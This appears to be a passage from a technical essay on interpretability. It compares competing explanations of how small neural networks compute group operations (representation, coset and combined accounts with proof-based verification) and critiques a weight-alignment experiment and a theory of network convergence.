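The template therefore has to describe what the solutions share. Take a hidden neuron with separate incoming weights for the two numbers, $\cos(\omega_ka+\phi)$ and $\cos(\omega_kb+\phi')$. A ReLU applied to their sum produces, among other terms, a positive multiple of their product, which is

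$$\tfrac12\cos\big(\omega_k(a+b)+\phi+\phi'\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big(\omega_k(a-b)+\phi-\phi'\big).$$

Only the first term depends on the sum $a+b$. It supports the right answer if the neuron's outgoing weights are $\cos(\omega_kc+\phi+\phi')$, and neurons with other phases can cancel the unwanted terms. The template is then a set of relations: each of the neuron's three lists of weights contains a single frequency, all three share that frequency, and the outgoing phase is the sum of the incoming phases. The template leaves open the frequency, the two incoming phases and the strength of the weights.

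Leaving the frequency open weakens the evidence only slightly. Specifying one of 56 frequencies takes 5.8 bits. If one frequency accounts for 95% of the variance in a list of 113 weights, using it to describe the weights takes about 244 fewer bits, before counting the bits needed to fit the phase and strength. The searcher also doesn't have to try all 3.8 million sets of five frequencies, because a Fourier transform of the weights shows directly which frequencies are present.

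The template should also leave the number of frequencies open. The forum post *How a network learns a finite group* describes one run on this task with a one-layer transformer, in which three frequencies held 94% of the embedding's squared weights, each with 14 to 23 times the share expected in a random matrix. Removing any one of the three raised the test loss by 9 to 17 nats, compared with at most 0.05 for any other frequency. The cosine formula explained about 55% of the variance in the network's scores, although 98% of the variance depended on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum. Most of the remainder lay at multiples of a frequency already in use, as expected, since a ReLU adds such harmonics. A template that required the exact formula would have rejected a network that plainly uses the algorithm.

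### Two explanations of the same networks

Addition modulo 113 is an example of composition in a group, where any two elements combine into a third and every element has an inverse. Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Their networks had a separate embedding for each input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

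They explain these networks with representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representations are $2\times2$ rotations, one for each frequency. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$.

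Their main network relied almost entirely on two irreducible representations of $S_5$. The sign representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation represents each rearrangement as a $4\times4$ matrix. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 belonged to the standard representation, and 2 never became active. Deleting the part of the hidden activity that carried the product in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

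Over 50 random seeds, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. A change of frequency modulo 113 may be only a relabelling of the inputs, but relabelling cannot explain these differences. The relabellings of $S_5$ that preserve composition just rename the five items, which cannot turn one irreducible representation into another. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern weak universality: networks draw their circuits from a common family but do not all choose the same members. A search is still manageable, since $S_5$ has only six irreducible representations besides the trivial one and therefore at most 63 combinations of them.

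Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and on $S_6$, the rearrangements of six items, and arrived at a different algorithm. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. One of their worked examples can be read as a test of whether item 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose that the rearrangement carried out first moves item 5 to place $j$, and that the second moves whatever is in place $i$ to place 1. The first contributes $2j-6$ to the neuron's input and the second contributes $6-2i$, so the total is

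$$2(j-i).$$

The total is zero exactly when $i=j$, which is when item 5 reaches place 1. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs has to cover the case $j<i$. Testing all 25 combinations of item and place identifies the combined rearrangement.

The rearrangements that send a given item to a given place form a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup that leaves one item where it is. Stander and colleagues concluded that the network narrows down the answer by checking which cosets contain it. Their account involves no matrix multiplication. They remark that it took extensive effort to work out why the two research teams had reached such different conclusions, even though the mathematics of the task is completely known.

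### Testing the explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, turned explanations of these networks into guarantees of accuracy. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a lower limit on the lead of the right answer over all others in the idealised network.
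3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead exceeds the possible departure. The real network must answer these correctly.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should let us guarantee an accuracy almost as high in less time.

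Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. For each network, the coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0%. They did not evaluate the representation explanation separately in their main comparison because, they argued, it treats the multiplication by ReLU neurons as a black box. They report that they got no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

Their own explanation combines the two. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space and permutes five evenly spaced vectors there. If $b$ and $b'$ are two of these five and $a$ is some fixed direction, the neuron for the pair $(b,b')$ has the weights

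$$w_{\text{left}}(x)=b^{\top}\rho(x)a,\qquad w_{\text{right}}(y)=-a^{\top}\rho(y)b',\qquad w_{\text{out}}(z)=-b^{\top}\rho(z)b',$$

up to scale. Each list has 120 entries, one per rearrangement. Requiring a neuron's left weights to belong to the standard representation leaves 16 numbers free. Requiring them to be constant on the five cosets of a given subgroup leaves five, and requiring both leaves four. Wu and colleagues prove that weights with both properties always have this form. The earlier researchers had therefore described the same neurons, and their disagreement is no evidence that different networks learned different algorithms.

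The combined explanation also specifies how neurons work together, requiring all 25 pairs to be present and to use the same $a$. With this explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, averaging 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. For about half the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation, either because $a$ varied between neurons or because some pairs were missing. The networks in which $a$ varied had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution.

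These 45 networks are better evidence of real variety than the dispute is. Only the relations between neurons distinguished them from the other 55. All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and belonged to a single representation, so a template applied to one neuron at a time would have matched every network.

A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their program had to use the worst case for everything the coset explanation left open, and some of those assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. To support the coset explanation, Stander and colleagues altered activations and measured the effect, but these experiments are not decisive either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold and found effects in the same direction.

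*How a network learns a finite group* compares the two explanations on two groups of 104 elements that have the same character table but different subgroups. In 105 matched pairs of transformers, a simple classifier could often identify from the residual stream which coset contained the answer, but it did no better than one that used only the representations the network had learned. This agrees with Wu and colleagues that the coset pattern comes with the representations. However, the experiment covered only normal subgroups, for which the cosets of the two inputs determine the coset of the result. In $S_5$, the neurons that check where a permutation sends an item use subgroups that are not normal, so the experiment did not examine the main coset mechanism.

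### McCann's attempt to align the weights

McCann compared trained weights directly, using the small bracket-checking transformers from the rotation experiments. McCann copied the embedding and output weights of one network, the primary network, into four others and froze those weights during training, so only the layers in between could differ.

For each of the four, McCann searched for the parameter symmetry that brought it closest to the primary network. The search covered the order of the heads, orthogonal changes of coordinates inside each head, the order and positive scale of the MLP neurons, and one rotation of the residual stream. It started from 16 random head orders, each with and without a rotation, and improved each of the 32 starting points in six rounds. A final step adjusted the rotation by gradient descent. The error is the mean squared difference per weight in the worst-matching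 matrix. Before the analysis, McCann had set the threshold for success at 0.001.

| Network | Behavioural divergence (threshold 0.0001) | Remaining weight error (threshold 0.001) | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000053 | 0.279 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.000190 | 0.280 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.000026 | 0.298 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.000024 | 0.264 | 0.52 |

Three of the four networks passed the behaviour test, which measures how far the output probabilities are from a reference, and network 2 narrowly failed. Yet every weight error was more than 260 times the threshold. The last column compares the damage from removing each of ten components, as predicted from the primary network, with the damage measured in the aligned network.

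McCann attributes a substantial fraction of the weight mismatch to heads that do almost nothing. McCann could remove two of the four heads in the primary network's second layer with almost no effect on the loss, although their OV products were about as large as those of working heads. Training does not push such heads to be alike in different networks. But these heads cannot account for the figures in the table by themselves, because those figures are for the worst-matching matrix, and the largest errors were in the second layer's MLP.

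### Real variety or a failed search?

The search shows clear signs of having stopped short. The final adjustment of the rotation roughly halved the errors, which had been between 0.49 and 0.58. Inside the heads, the search allowed only orthogonal changes of coordinates, which left out about half of the available freedom.

In a further experiment, McCann looked for a rotation that would lower a weighted sum of the weight error and the error between activations. With every weighting that included activations, the result was worse on both errors than the rotation found earlier from weights alone. The optimiser therefore missed a known rotation that would have scored better on the combined objective. Because of this failure, the experiment cannot establish McCann's conclusion that the best rotation for weights and the best one for activations lie in disconnected regions.

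However, all five networks have the same frozen embedding $E$, so an exact match requires $ER=E$, and the rotation $R$ cannot move any direction that the embedding uses. The activations fitted best after a large rotation. If that rotation moves those directions, it cannot be a parameter symmetry connecting these networks. McCann suggests a design in which the frozen matrices do not count against the rotation. But rotating only the inner layers would generally change the function, so a match found that way would not be a match up to symmetry.

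Freeing the embedding and output weights did not improve the match. Among networks trained entirely independently, the error was 6.8 to 8.6, with the increase concentrated in two output matrices. Adding the same vector to the weights of every output shifts every score by the same constant, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The search did not include this symmetry, which matters for those two matrices.

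The errors also lack a baseline. Two unrelated matrices whose entries have mean zero and variance $v$ have a mean squared difference of $2v$, but McCann does not give $v$ for these matrices, so an error of 0.28 could mean partial agreement or none at all. McCann built a decoy by averaging pairs of rows in one of the primary network's output matrices and leaving all other weights unchanged. The decoy's weight error was 0.357, not far above the errors in the table, but its behavioural divergence was almost 1,000 times that of the original. Weight error on this scale is therefore weak evidence of whether two networks work alike.

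The experiment shows real variety in the unused heads but does not establish it in the MLP. The correlations between ablation effects do not resolve this, because they depend on the same doubtful alignment. A useful control would scramble the primary network by a known symmetry and test whether the search recovers it, as Ainsworth and colleagues did for their method. The search could then compare heads by their QK and OV products, leave out the unused heads, and report each error relative to the error for unrelated weights.

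### The case for convergence

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks allow few different solutions. They aim to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, but their theorems concern any two networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's values into the other's on all the task's inputs, and strongly aligned if their neurons correspond one to one, up to scale.

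By their first theorem, weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment of the neurons used for the task. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its output affects the next layer. The proof relies on the bend that such a neuron creates in the next layer's values where its input crosses zero. An affine map can neither create nor remove a bend, so the other network must have a neuron that bends in the same place, and that place determines the neuron's input up to scale. If the task requires at least $m$ used neurons in a layer of width $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's neurons must have a counterpart, which is 78% for $m=400$ and $d=512$.

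The pair of networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand does not contradict this, because the neuron that passes on $1-x_1$ never reaches zero inside the square and so does not count as used.

A second theorem extends the result to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared, and no layer contains redundant neurons, then strong alignment spreads backwards through the layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Another version allows the counterparts of one layer's neurons to be spread over several nearby layers of the other network, so the two networks can carry out a step at somewhat different depths.

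This would help a template search, because there would be matching weights to find. If the neurons of two successive layers correspond across networks, and the outputs of the earlier layer's neurons are linearly independent on the data, the weights between the layers must also agree up to order and scale.

But zippering starts from alignment at the last layer, which solving the same task does not guarantee. In the idealised algorithm for modular addition, for example, a network that uses only frequency 3 and one that uses only frequency 7 both give the right answer every time, with the scores $\cos(\omega_3(a+b-c))$ and $\cos(\omega_7(a+b-c))$. No affine map turns the first list of scores into the second for all inputs, because waves of different frequencies are linearly independent. Removing redundancy does not help, since a single-frequency network can still use any of the 56 frequencies.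 The theorems remain true, but they do not support the broader claim by Yamins and Nayebi that good performance on a hard task eventually forces neurons to correspond. That claim would at least have to allow for symmetries of the task.

Small errors at the last layer can also grow on the way back. If the error there is $e$, and the error can grow by a factor of at most $L_\ell$ at each step, the share of neurons in layer $r$ that match with accuracy $\theta$ is at least

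$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}.$$

If each of five steps could triple the error, guaranteeing that 90% of 512 neurons match with an accuracy of 0.9 would require $e$ to be below 0.003. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how much each step can multiply the error in real architectures, so nobody knows whether the guarantee is informative for a trained network.

Whether trained networks lack redundancy is also an open question. Yamins and Nayebi argue that most neurons in a layer may well be in use, because larger language models keep improving with more data and computing power, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and they propose measuring redundancy by pruning neurons or retraining with narrower layers. The small networks in this section had idle parts, including two silent neurons among the 128 of Chughtai and colleagues and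 McCann's two unused heads.

Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks by Huang and others in which harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike across random seeds but their weights less alike. They regard this as support for their position, since reordering, rescaling and redundant units let many different sets of weights perform the same computation. The finding may also be a problem for a search that reads only weights, because undoing the parameter symmetries will not make the weights alike if redundant units cause much of the difference.

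### Why the residual stream is exempt

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hidden neurons in a transformer's MLPs behave like those in ordinary networks, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Attention heads also correspond as whole units, up to changes of coordinates inside each head. In the residual stream, they conclude that weak alignment spreads from layer to layer, but individual coordinates need not correspond.

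The proof for neurons does not apply to the stream because no nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. No coordinate therefore produces its own bend that another network would have to reproduce. Adam may still favour particular axes, but the task does not require this.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that tests for matching coordinates miss the correspondence when applied to the residual stream. This may explain why Kapoor and others did not find matching coordinates in vision transformers. Yamins and Nayebi's transformer results cover MLPs with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and they expect the argument to extend to GELU.
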